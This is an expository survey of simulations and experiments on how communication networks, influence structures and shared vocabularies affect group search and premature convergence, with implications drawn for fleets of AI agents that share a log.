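In the last row of the table, each partner proposes a complete blade and receives that blade's own payoff, so neither partner's test depends on the other's choices. The partner with the lower payoff then moves to the other's position. The partners don't merge their maps, so each keeps an independent view of the grid. This arrangement did at least as well as map-sharing on every grid. However, it was slower on two peaks, with a total payoff of 387 against 451 for partners who communicated once in 20 rounds. It also requires many more experiments and a full exchange of designs and results.

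### Seven learners who influence one another's beliefs

Koçak, Levinthal and Puranam (2023), in *The Dual Challenge of Search and Coordination for Organizational Adaptation*, study a larger group and seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their simulations, influence between members makes them less likely to settle too early, and a team of equals can explore too much.

Seven agents repeatedly choose among seven options. One option has a basic value of 1, and the others have lower values that the model draws at random. An agent that chooses option k receives

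$$\pi = v_k\,[1 - \chi\,(1 - F_k)]$$

Here v_k is the option's basic value, F_k is the share of the other agents who chose it in the same period, and χ sets how much coordination matters. An agent's payoff doesn't depend on the others if χ is 0, and if χ is 1, an agent gets nothing when no other agent chooses the same option. Choosing the same option stands for taking compatible actions, so the model also covers agents who do different jobs that have to fit together.

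In an appendix to *The Dual Challenge of Search and Coordination for Organizational Adaptation*, Koçak and colleagues work through a case with two options, worth 1 and 0.75, and χ = 0.8. If everyone chooses the worse option, each agent gets 0.75, and an agent that switches alone to the better option gets only 0.20. The better option yields more only once about four in ten agents have chosen it. With χ = 0.2, a lone switcher would get 0.80 and gain by moving. In general, the group is stuck on an option worth v whenever v is greater than 1 − χ, because no single agent can gain by leaving. This differs from joint myopia, in which the partners stop looking at the alternatives, because here an agent may try the better option and get a bad result when the others don't switch too.

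The agents are reinforcement learners, which means that they learn from payoffs which choices to repeat. Each starts with random beliefs about how good the options are. After choosing an option, it averages the payoff into its belief about that option. It then combines its own beliefs with the average beliefs of the agents that influence it:

$$b_i = w\,b'_i + (1 - w)\,\bar{b}'_{\text{others}}$$

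Here, b′ is an agent's beliefs after learning from the payoff but before social influence, and w is the weight the agent gives to its own view. In a crowd, every agent has w = 1, so no agent influences another. In a flat team, every agent has w = 0.5. In a hierarchy, the leader has w = 1 and the others have w = 0.5, so the leader influences the others but they don't influence the leader. The leader has no extra knowledge and cannot give orders.

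Agents usually choose the option they rate highest. At the model's standard setting, an agent that rates one option 0.1 higher than another is about seven times as likely to choose the higher-rated one.

Koçak and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 random sets of options. When agents didn't need to coordinate, flat teams earned the most in both the short and long run. When they did need to coordinate, hierarchies generally had the highest total payoff after 50 periods, but crowds led after 500. Hierarchies agreed fastest and were also the most likely to get stuck on an option that was not the best.

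### Agreeing in belief without agreeing in action

Flat teams had trouble coordinating, although their members' beliefs became almost identical even faster than those in a hierarchy. This happened because averaging different opinions makes them less decisive. Suppose one agent rates two options at 0.9 and 0.1, and another rates them at 0.1 and 0.9. If each gives half its weight to the other's view, both end up rating the options at 0.5 and 0.5. They now agree perfectly, but each chooses at random, so they make the same choice only half the time. When their choices differ, both get a low payoff, which makes it harder to learn that either option is good.

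If the first agent is a leader who ignores the second agent's opinion, it keeps its ratings of 0.9 and 0.1 and goes on choosing the first option. The second agent still starts at 0.5 and 0.5, but it can now learn from its experiments, because it gets a good payoff when it joins the leader and a poor one when it doesn't. The leader makes learning easier by keeping its choice fixed while the others vary theirs, instead of everyone changing at once.

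The leader in this model is a common reference point, much like March's code, but it works best when subordinates cannot influence it. Performance dropped sharply if even one could. A hierarchy also did badly when Koçak and colleagues stopped the leader from learning from its own payoffs.

A flat team can reduce the blurring if its members trust their own experience more. When coordination mattered, the best weight on own experience (w) in a fully connected team was around 0.9, compared with the standard 0.5. Flat teams also did relatively better when individual agents were less inclined to experiment, because averaging left the agents undecided, which made them explore more than they otherwise would have.

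### Why the two models seem to disagree

The models disagree mostly because messages affect agents' beliefs differently in each. In the windmill model, a message contains a true distinction the sender has discovered, and it makes the receiver's map more precise where the sender has already been looking. Frequent messages therefore draw both partners to the same region. In Koçak and colleagues' model, agents exchange ratings of all seven options, and these ratings begin as guesses. Averaging them weakens each agent's early favourite, so the agent tries more options.

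The models also give different results for groups that don't communicate. Silent engineers do badly even after 500 rounds, but crowds eventually do best in the other model. The crowd's payoffs reward partial agreement. An agent gets a higher payoff when three of its six colleagues match its choice than when only one does, so the group can move towards agreement gradually. On the two-peak grid, a near miss earns no payoff. The crowd's members also keep experimenting at a steady rate, whereas the engineers stop once their results no longer surprise them.

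The windmill figures above are mostly final payoffs, while Koçak and colleagues compare totals over time, which favour quick agreement. The windmill model also varies how often two partners communicate, whereas Koçak and colleagues' model has seven agents exchange beliefs every period and varies who influences whom.

In both models, groups that agree quickly risk settling for a second-best option. The hierarchy, like frequent communication on the ridge with one higher peak, produces good results sooner but leads to a somewhat worse final choice. Neither model supports a general rule that more communication means less exploration.

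### Which assumptions fit AI agents

AI agents can exchange information with almost no effort, so the windmill model overstates the burden of communication for them by making each request take a turn. If agents read a shared log before every experiment, they communicate at close to the model's highest rate or above it. When the log contains correct results, mostly about ideas the group already favours, joint myopia is the more relevant danger. When agents instead exchange opinions about untested options and compromise, they are closer to Koçak and colleagues' flat team, and may agree in their messages but still do work that doesn't fit together. A single plan that the agents cannot edit could help them the way the leader does.

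Easy communication also makes the best arrangement in the windmill table more practical. Two coding agents can each write a complete program, run the same tests and continue from the better version. This makes sense when a test takes seconds, but much less so when every test is a long training run.

Neither model matches how language models communicate. Knudsen and Srikanth assume that partners pass on correct information and the recipient uses it properly. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates three conditions behind this assumption: the message format must preserve what matters, the sender must pick the relevant evidence, and the recipient must use it correctly.

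Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, found that agents often fail to send the right evidence. They had 40 agents look for hidden combinations, such as the settings of a program for avoiding aircraft collisions. If one agent shows that a particular setting is wrong, every agent that hears about it can discard all the combinations containing that setting. For tasks of this kind, Zheng and colleagues derive roughly how many others each agent must hear from before the group eliminates wrong combinations faster than it generates new ones:

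$$d_c \simeq \frac{2L \ln b}{mT}$$

L is the number of possible settings, b is the number of new combinations generated from each surviving one, m is the number of tests per agent per round, and T is the number of settings in the answer. For the aircraft program, L is 46, b is 2, m is 1 and T is 6, which gives about 10.6. The paper's fuller formula gives 10.9. Simple rule-following agents came close to the theory. Agents running Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, needed to hear from about 13 others when the system sent every result automatically, but about 29 when they chose what to report. They often left out results, especially negative ones, which rule combinations out.

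Zheng and colleagues also found that more reasoning could narrow the group's search. When they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-6 Luna, the average number of different settings that agents tested in the aircraft task fell from 25.5 to 11.3. The agents concentrated on the tests that looked most informative. Individually, they were at least as likely to complete the task, but they gained less from one another's results because their tests overlapped so much. This resembles joint myopia, except that the overlap comes at least partly from agents reasoning alike, not only from what they tell one another.

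Koçak and colleagues assume that every agent keeps experimenting, which may not hold for language models. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent chose 50 times between a better and a worse peer to delegate work to. A standard algorithm mostly chose the better peer and occasionally checked the other. The language models usually settled on one peer within a few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. In Koçak and colleagues' simulations, a flat team works relatively well for agents that experiment little, so exchanging beliefs might make such models less likely to stick with an early choice. This is a guess based on simulated learners, and language models may not average opinions as those learners do.

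Both simulations also start their agents with independent views, but copies of one language model have much in common from the outset, which should make coordination easier. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a pilot study of a game in which four players do best if they all cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. Without messages, groups of four different models never cooperated, while groups with two pairs of related models did so 52.2 percent of the time. One-word messages raised these rates to 96.7 and 100 percent, but the players already knew which outcome was best and didn't have to search for it.

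## Experiments with people: how communication changes search

Simulated searchers copy one another by fixed rules, but people decide when to copy others and when to try something new. To find out whether networks affect people in the same way, experimenters randomly assign participants to different networks and give every group the same problem, so a consistent difference in results is an effect of the network. However, the sessions last only minutes or hours. The participants also arrive with different schooling, habits and hunches, so these experiments can't show how a group behaves when all its members learned from the same data, as copies of a language model did.

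### A broad hill and a narrow peak

Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, asked people to guess numbers. A hidden curve determined the points for each guess, and players saw their own guesses and scores and those of their neighbours. Sloman, Goldstone and Gonzalez (2019), in *Complex exploration dynamics from simple heuristics in a collective learning environment*, reanalysed 205 of these games. Each game had 15 rounds and 5 to 19 players, who guessed numbers from 0 to 100 and received slightly noisy scores.

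In some groups, players saw everyone else, and in others, arranged as a lattice, they saw only their neighbors. The hardest curve had a broad hill worth 50 points and a narrow peak worth 70. Players tended to do better on this curve in the lattice, as Lazer and Friedman's simulation suggests they would. Mason and colleagues also found that members of a group tended to converge on similar solutions even when an equally good alternative existed. This didn't lower their scores, but it means that a group's agreement on an option is poor evidence that it is the best one.

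Sloman and colleagues measured how much of the range each player's guesses covered. Variance would have been misleading, because a player who alternates between 0 and 100 has a very high variance but has tried only two places. On the hardest curve, players who could see everyone explored less than the average across all conditions, and players in the lattice explored more.

The players seem to have stayed close to guesses that scored well and moved further away after guesses that scored badly. This works if a player has some idea of what a good score is. On the hardest curve, few players found the narrow peak. To the rest, 50 points looked like the best possible score, so they behaved much like players on a curve with a single peak. A fleet of agents that doesn't know the best attainable score has the same difficulty, and a shared log doesn't help if all the agents' results come from around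 the same peak.

### Why the faster networks won in 2012

Mason and Watts, in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), ran 256 web-based experiments with groups of 16 on a problem that should have favoured slow, inefficient networks, but the efficient networks did better. Groups that shared information also had better average success than people working independently, because good solutions spread.

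Mason and Watts attribute this to the players' decisions about when to explore, which depended on the network, strategic considerations, and how the payoffs of the different peaks compared. Mason (2011) describes the strategic problem in a similar game, in which each player saw where three others had searched and what they had earned. Individuals benefited from copying a good solution, but the group did better if its members explored. Players who explore therefore help the group but do worse themselves, like the slow learners in March's model.

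Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, propose a different explanation based on clustering, the degree to which a person's contacts are also in contact with one another. Mason and Watts's inefficient networks contained many tight local clusters. According to the 2014 working paper version of *Facts and Figuring*, Lazer and Friedman's networks lacked them. Someone in a cluster may see several neighbours using the same solution, mistake this for a consensus, and adopt it too. On this account, slow communication still protects exploration, but only if the network isn't tightly clustered.

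In Barkoczi and Galesic's account, by contrast, slow networks help only when searchers copy the best performer. An experiment in *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) fits this account. In 16 competitions, data scientists worked in groups on statistical modelling problems and adopted a solution only if it was better than their own. Groups with inefficient (slow) networks consistently found better solutions.

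This result is some evidence about AI fleets, because building statistical models is similar to the work they do. Mason and Watts's result suggests that slower communication is not always better.

### Sharing facts and sharing theories

In all these games, a player who learned what a neighbour had tried also learned a solution they could copy. Shore and colleagues separated information from solutions by giving groups of 16 a mystery to solve. Participants had 25 minutes to work out who would carry out a terrorist attack, what the target was, where it would happen and when. Each started with two clues and could search a database of 69 to 83 facts once a minute. They could pass clues to their neighbours with comments, enter their own answers, and look up their neighbours' answers. Each person earned money for every minute they had a correct answer entered, but nobody learned during the session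 whether an answer was right.

Shore and colleagues ran 51 sessions with four networks. One consisted of four loosely joined cliques of four people. Another arranged such cliques in a hierarchy. A third replaced some links within the cliques with shortcuts across the group. The last was a ring in which each person had two neighbours. The table gives their estimates for a group's first session with the first set of clues. The third column shows the average number of times members of the group found each fact.

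| Network | Clustering (0 to 1) | Finds per different fact | Different theories proposed | Group's pay per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cliques | 0.67 | 4.0 | 35 | $3.92 |
| Hierarchy of cliques | 0.73 | 4.1 | 36 | $3.66 |
| Cliques with shortcuts | 0.30 | 4.2 | 41 | $3.56 |
| Ring | 0 | 4.8 | 41 | $3.26 |

People in cliques knew which facts their neighbours had found, so they repeated less of each other's searching. But they also knew what their neighbours had concluded, and the two clustered networks produced fewer different theories. The fairest comparison is between separate cliques and cliques with shortcuts, because people in both had about 3.5 links. People in the ring had only two, so their results may partly reflect having fewer contacts.

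Shore and colleagues describe the first effect as wider exploration of information, but their estimates imply that all four kinds of network ended up with about the same number of different facts, roughly 65. With at most 83 facts to find, there was little room for one group to discover many more than another. Clustering mainly saved effort. If there were many more facts to find, groups could use that effort to find new ones.

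The separate cliques also earned the most, significantly more than the ring or the cliques with shortcuts. Having fewer theories evidently didn't lower their earnings much, because success depended mostly on assembling the right clues, usually about five for each question. Shore and colleagues say that a variety of theories could matter more in other problems. Among people who copied at all, those in more clustered positions were more likely to copy a wrong theory, which suggests that clustering also did some harm within the groups. This is a correlation between individuals, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of whole networks.

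A shared log usually contains both facts and theories. "This dataset, with these settings, scored 61" is a fact that saves other agents from repeating the run. "Reasoning data is what matters" is a theory, and agents that read it may stop looking at other data. Shore and colleagues suggest that people should share raw information widely but keep their working theories to themselves, or that organizations should use differently structured networks for the two. The operator of a fleet of agents could similarly publish every result to all agents at once but show each agent's interpretation only to a few others, or only after a delay.

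Such a separation would be incomplete. Shore and colleagues point out that people choose which facts to look for based on a theory, even when they don't state it. A log of facts alone can therefore still be one-sided. A leaderboard also blurs the distinction, because each entry is both a measured result and a complete solution that others can adopt.

### Working apart between meetings

An operator can also change when members communicate. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) had groups of three look for the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map. This is a rugged problem, because a route that no small change can improve may still be far from the shortest. Each person made 17 attempts, in rounds of up to 50 seconds. Members of some groups saw one another's latest routes in every round after the first, members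 of others saw them only every third round, and the rest never saw them.

| | Constant contact | Contact every third round | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Different routes tried per group | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Attempts close to the shortest route, before anyone had found it | 18.5% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Share of those attempts that led to an improvement | 2.9% | 8.9% | 7.1% |
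| Groups that found the shortest route when members could reload their best one | 39.1% | 39.3% | 38.1% |

Contact raised the average quality of the routes, and occasional contact raised it as much as constant contact did. The typical excess over the shortest route was roughly 40 percent larger for people working alone than for people with occasional contact. However, constant contact worsened the best route a group found, while occasional contact did not. Groups with occasional contact found the shortest route more often than groups without contact, but the difference was small enough to be chance, so someone who cares only about the best result would have little reason to prefer occasional contact to none.

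The groups in constant contact are among the clearest cases of premature convergence in people. Their members came close to the shortest route more often than anyone else, but rarely improved from there. Other groups found the shortest route more often with the same number of attempts, and those that met every third round did so without lowering their average quality.

In groups with occasional contact, even the leading player improved more in rounds when the others' routes were visible than in other rounds, although none of those routes was better than the leader's own. A longer route can still contain correct sections that the best one lacks. After two rounds apart, the others' routes contained more of these sections than they did in groups with constant contact, so the leader had more to learn from them.

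This advantage largely disappeared when Bernstein and colleagues let people reload their own best route with one click. Average quality rose, but groups tried 20 to 30 percent fewer different routes, and all three arrangements found the shortest one about equally often. A saved solution drew people back to routes they had already tried, much as seeing a colleague's solution did.

AI agents almost always have storage of this kind. They can reopen their best program or trained model at any time, so just hiding the shared log for a few hours may help them less than the breaks helped people without storage. It could still help, since Cai and colleagues' procedure improved results even though it kept the agent's files. However, that procedure also used parallel continuations, which made the agent try more than one way forward and may explain some of the improvement.

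### Combining separate discoveries

Parts of different solutions can matter even more when one discovery requires two earlier ones. *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) compared groups whose members could all see one another's solutions with groups that were only partly connected. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students in groups of six looked for a cure for a virus by mixing six ingredients. The most effective cures required two intermediate discoveries, A and B.

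No fully connected group reached the most complex cures. ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) reports a 58 percent success rate in the partly connected groups, where people saw only the solutions of those in their own subset. The article gives this as a share of members, but it is probably a share of groups, because 144 students make 24 groups of six, and seven successes in twelve groups is 58 percent. With so few groups the exact rate is uncertain, but a difference between seven successes and none would be unlikely to arise by chance.

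Derex and Boyd attribute the success to diversity. If everyone sees discovery A immediately, they will probably all work on improving it, and nobody will make discovery B. Separate subgroups can follow different paths long enough to make both. But someone must then learn of both discoveries, so completely isolated subgroups would fail, as they did in Fang and colleagues' simulation.

The result also depends on what people do with the solutions they see. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) simulates groups whose members can either copy a better solution or work with a colleague who has a different perspective to find solutions that neither would reach alone. Slow networks led to better outcomes than highly connected ones when members mostly copied, but worse outcomes when they mostly collaborated. Groups that only copied often did worse than the same number of individuals working independently.

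Mason and Watts found that connected groups did better than independent searchers, which seems to contradict this result. But they report average success, whereas *Copy or collaborate?* reports the highest payoff in the group. The experiment with routes measured both, and constant contact improved the average but worsened the best result.

### When the group's answer is an average

Some groups don't need to find one excellent solution. They estimate a quantity, such as a price or the number of crimes in a year, and use the average of their members' guesses. Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, found that seeing others' estimates narrowed their spread. Whether this matters can be worked out from an identity that holds for any set of guesses x₁ to xₙ with average x̄ and any true value θ:

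$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The squared error of a group's average guess equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 90, 100 and 170, for an average of 120. If they all move halfway towards that average, their guesses become 105, 110 and 145. The spread has halved and the members are more accurate on the whole, but the group's average is still 120. Their closer agreement seems well founded, although the group as a whole knows no more than before.

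Influence can also improve the average if the people who are most wrong change their minds most. If only the person who guessed 170 moves halfway to the average, to 145, the group's estimate falls from 120 to about 112. If only the other two move halfway towards 170, the estimate rises to 145. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* that influence can make a group more accurate. Bernstein and colleagues attribute such gains to people with poor estimates and little confidence revising towards the average after they see what others think.

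When the spread of estimates narrows, the estimates can therefore become more or less accurate, depending on which members revise theirs. Narrowing does more direct harm when a group is searching for one outstanding solution, because it removes the outlying attempts that might have included that solution.

Limiting contact has drawbacks when each person holds a piece of the evidence. In *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, Brocas and Carrillo (2025) gave groups with a common goal noisy information that members could share only locally. Groups agreed on the correct action less often in larger networks with fewer local links when the signals were unevenly distributed, and small pockets of people held on to mistaken beliefs. Those pockets made the group's beliefs more diverse, but only because their members lacked evidence that others had.

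## Shared vocabularies in teams: theory and experiments

People who hold different pieces of evidence can combine them only if they understand one another's words. Groups that work together often develop shorthand, as when a police dispatcher uses a two-word code for "officer down". This shorthand is a communication code, a shared mapping from situations to labels. A short label can convey a lot of information because both sides already know which situations it could refer to.

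A code might also narrow what a group looks for, since people may overlook things they have no word for. In March's model, agreement on the organizational code ended learning, but that code contained beliefs about what was true. A communication code contains only categories, so the claim that it narrows a group's search needs separate evidence.

### Precise words for common events

Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, model a salesman who passes customers' problems on to an engineer. The two can learn only K words, so they divide all possible problems into K groups and give each group one word. When the engineer hears a word, they still have to find out which problem in that group the customer has. The expected cost of this diagnosis is

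$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, d(n_k)$$

Here p_k is the probability that word k comes up, n_k is the number of problems it covers, and d(n) is the cost of finding the right problem among n.

The best code has precise words for common problems and broad words for rare ones. If a broad word covered a common problem and a precise word covered a rare one, swapping the two problems would leave each word as broad as before. The team would then use the precise word more often, so its words would be more precise on average.

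For example, suppose a software company has two support teams, and each has two labels for four kinds of fault: login, payment, display and printing. In team A, 70 percent of the faults concern login and 10 percent concern each of the others. In team B, 70 percent concern payment and 10 percent concern each of the others. The effort needed to diagnose a fault equals the number of kinds of fault its label covers. If team A uses one label for login and the other for everything else, its expected effort per fault is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6. With the same labels, team B's expected effort is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8.

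| Code | Cost to team A | Cost to team B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Login" and "everything else" | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| "Payment" and "everything else" | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Two faults under each label | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Each team does best with its own code. If they have to share one and are equally busy, the even split has the lowest cost, but no fault has a word of its own. The even split is also safer if the mix of faults changes. If team A's customers began to report mostly payment faults, the cost of its specialized code would be 2.8, while that of the even split would still be 2.0. Crémer and colleagues conjecture that codes last longest in environments that are either very stable or very unpredictable. A specialized code needs no revision in a stable environment, and only a general code is useful in an unpredictable one.

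Whether two teams should share a code depends on how much they gain from working together, for example by taking each other's customers when one team is overloaded. If the gain is small, the teams should keep separate codes. They can also employ a translator, which Crémer and colleagues see as one function of a manager. In their model, it is never best to mix common words with special words for each partner, because anyone who deals with both teams has to learn all the words. The researchers consider this result too strong to hold exactly in practice.

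The model assumes that the organization picks the best code. When individuals choose for themselves, the shared code favours whoever adopted it first, according to an earlier version of the paper. Team B could have a cost of 2.8 just because team A started earlier. The first agents to write in a fleet's shared log may similarly influence the fleet's vocabulary.

### How teams form codes, and what happens when they merge

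In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), Weber and Camerer created two-person "firms" in the laboratory. Both members had the same 16 photographs of offices. In each round, the manager learned which eight photographs the employee had to pick, and in what order, then described them in any words they liked. The two swapped roles every round and earned more for finishing faster.

One pair first described a picture in several sentences, mentioning three people, two computers, some charts and a woman's short blond hair. After a few rounds they called it "PowerPoint". Another pair called the same picture "Guy hunching". The average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the twentieth.

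In 11 sessions, Weber and Camerer then merged two firms, so that one manager described pictures to their old employee and to one from the other firm. The average time rose from 52 seconds just before the merger to 130. It was 111 seconds over the first five rounds after the merger and 61 over the next five. The old employee slowed down too. Five control groups that had three members from the start were as fast as the pairs, so the extra listener was probably not the cause.

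Although participants had seen both firms' earlier times, they underestimated how long rounds would take after the merger. They predicted 69 seconds per round on average, and the actual figure was 86. They also blamed one another. Employees from the acquired firm rated their new manager's competence at 4.8 out of 9, compared with 6.7 for their old partner. Even so, the merged firms were much faster than beginners were, starting in the first round, and they recovered most of the lost speed within ten rounds.

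Groups whose members work together from the start can also fail to develop a common code. In an experiment at two universities in Istanbul, groups of three played 120 rounds in which one member described an abstract shape to another. The third member either listened in or heard a recording of rain. Afterwards, each member separately described all 16 shapes.

Groups whose members could listen in were more likely to end up with a label that all three used, and to have only one such label. Pairs communicated faster in groups with shared labels. In the last round with a given shape, they took 11.4 seconds on average if at least two members shared a label, and 13.9 seconds if all three used different ones.

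The experimenters also varied the roles. In some groups, one member only described shapes, another only guessed, and the third did both. In others, everyone described shapes to one partner and guessed for the other. Roles made no difference on average, but groups of strangers with unequal roles were less likely to agree on a common label and more likely to keep different labels for different partners. Prior acquaintance was not randomly assigned, so the strangers may also have differed from the other groups in other respects. Given enough time, all the kinds of group communicated equally well, but the differences in their labels remained.

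Reagans, Burt and Liu (2026), in *Jargonization, Language Development, and Team Performance*, ran a similar task online with 465 people in 93 teams of five. Each member had a different set of abstract shapes, and the team had to work out by text chat which shape they all had. The median time per trial fell from nearly nine minutes at first to just over one minute by the fifteenth trial, though only about one team in five got that far. Over the trials, messages went from full sentences about rabbit-like ears and triangles to lists such as "priest, swimmer, kneeler, bunny, sitter".

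Reagans and colleagues measured jargon as the proportion of nouns, verbs and adjectives in a team's messages, and shared language as the similarity between consecutive messages. Teams that used more jargon developed a shared language faster. They were also more accurate in trials where their shared language was still weak. When shared language was two standard deviations below average, teams with average jargon got 0.77 more answers right out of five than teams with jargon one standard deviation below average. When shared language was above average, teams were already nearly perfect, so more jargon made no difference.

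These results are weaker evidence than the number of teams suggests. Reagans and colleagues assigned teams to communication networks at random, but the teams determined how much jargon they used. Both language measures also come from the same messages, so if five people all type the same list of nouns, their team scores high on both jargon and shared language. Reagans and colleagues did not preregister their hypotheses, and they give this as a reason for caution.

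The comparison between networks is better evidence about causes. Teams whose members could all write to each other developed a shared language fastest, but as that language developed, their accuracy improved less than that of more centralized teams. Fast agreement on words is therefore not a reliable sign that the words are useful.

### Which differences are hardest to overcome

Weber and Camerer's firms mostly had different names for the same picture, so after the merger people had to learn new labels. Koçak and Puranam (2022), in *Separated by a Common Language*, found in simulations that unlearning old labels is harder than learning new ones. The most serious problems came from code clashes, in which two codes connect the same labels and situations differently. Clashes were probably hardest to resolve when the two sides shared a set of labels but had developed their codes in different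 task environments.

Crémer and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. In April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing everyone aboard. The Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft", but the Army pilots did not. The Army pilots therefore didn't think they were breaking the rules by being there, and the Air Force pilots didn't expect to find American helicopters in the area. Because both services knew the word "aircraft", they had little reason to ask what the other meant by it, as they might have done with an unfamiliar word.

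AI agents could easily have the same problem. Copies of one model tend to choose the same words, so two teams with different tasks might both write "clean data" and mean different things. *Ambiguity Can Compensate for Semantic Differences in Human-AI Communication* suggests a partial remedy for machines that talk to people. In its simulations, a moderately ambiguous starting code helped a machine adapt to a new user who meant something different by the same words.

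### Does a shared code reduce exploration?

A code makes familiar cases quicker to discuss, which may leave more time for search and doesn't by itself narrow it. A code could narrow a search if it made unforeseen cases hard to express, or if people kept using labels that no longer fitted because changing them was too much work.

Camerer and Weber (2003), in *Organizational codes in the lab*, a draft they marked as incomplete, come closest to testing how groups with an established code handle new cases. Their 63 pairs first spent 30 rounds naming scenes from Asian cities. "Rigid" pairs saw the same eight pictures every time, while "flexible" pairs saw eight drawn at random from a set of 24. Both types of pair then named new scenes, set in offices. At first, the rigid pairs used about 22 more characters per round than the flexible pairs, took about nine seconds longer and earned about 11 cents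 less. These differences largely disappeared within 30 rounds.

This might mean that a settled code makes it harder to adapt, but the flexible pairs had also practised naming three times as many pictures, so they may have become better at inventing names. The rigid pairs' old labels can't have interfered much, because they referred to cities and the new pictures showed offices. The estimates are also uncertain. The difference in earnings is only 1.6 times its standard error, and the results are weaker if one includes the sessions that Camerer and Weber dropped because of slow software.

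Another experiment in the same draft gives some evidence against the idea that a consistent code is a handicap. In groups of four, either one permanent manager always named the pictures or the members took turns. Groups with a permanent manager earned more, and they stayed ahead when Camerer and Weber replaced all the pictures. But their codes were harder for newcomers to understand. In three of the 12 groups where a new employee joined a permanent manager, the manager essentially gave up explaining the labels, and the newcomer kept making 1.8 to 3.4 mistakes per round, out of four pictures.

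A shared code can also preserve a mistake. One of the city pictures showed people on bicycles and motorbikes in Ho Chi Minh City traffic, but every group took it for an indoor audience and called it something like "lecture" or "crowd inside". One participant enlarged the picture and noticed the mistake, but thought it was too late to change the name. The wrong name did no harm because it only had to identify the picture. A wrong name in a research log could do more harm. If agents label a method "unstable" after one faulty run, later agents may not test it again. Such a label expresses a belief about the method as well as classifying it, so it works more like March's code.

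Codes may also influence what people notice. In *The emergence of language differences in artificial codes*, groups that saw figures in varying positions developed different codes from groups that saw figures with varying shapes. The code people used then affected how they shared their view of a new figure. This is some evidence that a code affects how people handle unforeseen cases, but it doesn't show that they try fewer options.

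The evidence on language models has a similar gap. Parfenova and two co-authors (2025) simulated 7,500 discussions in which groups of models labelled texts, and found that the models' output varied along fewer dimensions in later rounds. Some narrowing is normal when a group settles on labels, and it doesn't show whether the group missed better ones.

The table shows which effects each study measured.

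| Study | Speed or accuracy on familiar cases | Handling of new cases | Difficulty of changing or merging codes | Breadth of search for solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Camerer | Yes | No | Yes, after a merger | No |
| Istanbul experiment | Yes | No | Partly, through the labels that remained | No |
| Reagans and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Koçak and Puranam (simulation) | No | No | Yes | No |
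| Camerer and Weber | Yes | Yes | Only through one participant's account | No |
| *The emergence of language differences in artificial codes* | No | Yes, with a new figure | No | No |

Experiments that measure how widely a group searches after it has formed a code appear rare. The most direct support for the claim that a shared code narrows search comes from simulation. In Knudsen and Srikanth's model, simulated windmill engineers told each other about distinctions such as pine versus oak. When they did so often, joint myopia kept them in one region of the grid. But the engineers also learned from these messages where to look, so the model doesn't isolate the effect of having the same categories.

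An experiment could separate the two. Groups would first develop a code on one set of problems, then look for the best solution to a new problem, such as the shortest route through 25 cities. Half the groups would keep their code, and the rest would have to use ordinary language. The experimenters would count how many different solutions each group tried. They would show members the same number of colleagues' solutions in both conditions, since groups with an efficient code might otherwise search less widely only because they had more time to copy one another.

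## Experiments on conventions among language-model agents

In the naming game, players choose among equally good names and earn points only for choosing the same one. This differs from tasks in which pairs of people name pictures, where they can tell whether a label works because a bad one slows them down. If a group agrees in the naming game, either its members influenced one another or they had the same preference from the start.

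Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, a paper that *Science Advances* published in 2025, used language models as the players. The game repeats four steps:

1. A program picks two agents at random from the group.
2. Each agent sees a list of ten letters in random order and chooses one, without knowing the other's choice.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
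4. Each agent adds the round to its memory, which holds both players' choices and the points for its last five rounds.

The instructions tell an agent to maximize its own points. They don't mention a group, so the game looks to the agent like 100 rounds with a single partner. Agents that choose at random match their partner one time in ten and lose 35 points per round on average.

Ashery and colleagues ran groups of 24 copies of one model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama. At first, several letters were about equally common, and then one became more common and replaced the rest. With three of the four models, the group agreed on a letter by about population round 15 (the average agent gets a turn or two per population round). Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. In further runs with Llama 3, groups of up to 200 agents agreed in about as many rounds, and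 groups could also agree when choosing from all 26 letters.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have seen the naming game in their training data and may just be reproducing its known result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the bias towards particular names differs between models, which knowledge of the game would not explain. This dispute matters less to someone operating a fleet of agents, because the agents agree whichever explanation is right. It matters more for predicting how agents will behave in situations unlike any in their training data.

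### Groups with preferences that their members lack

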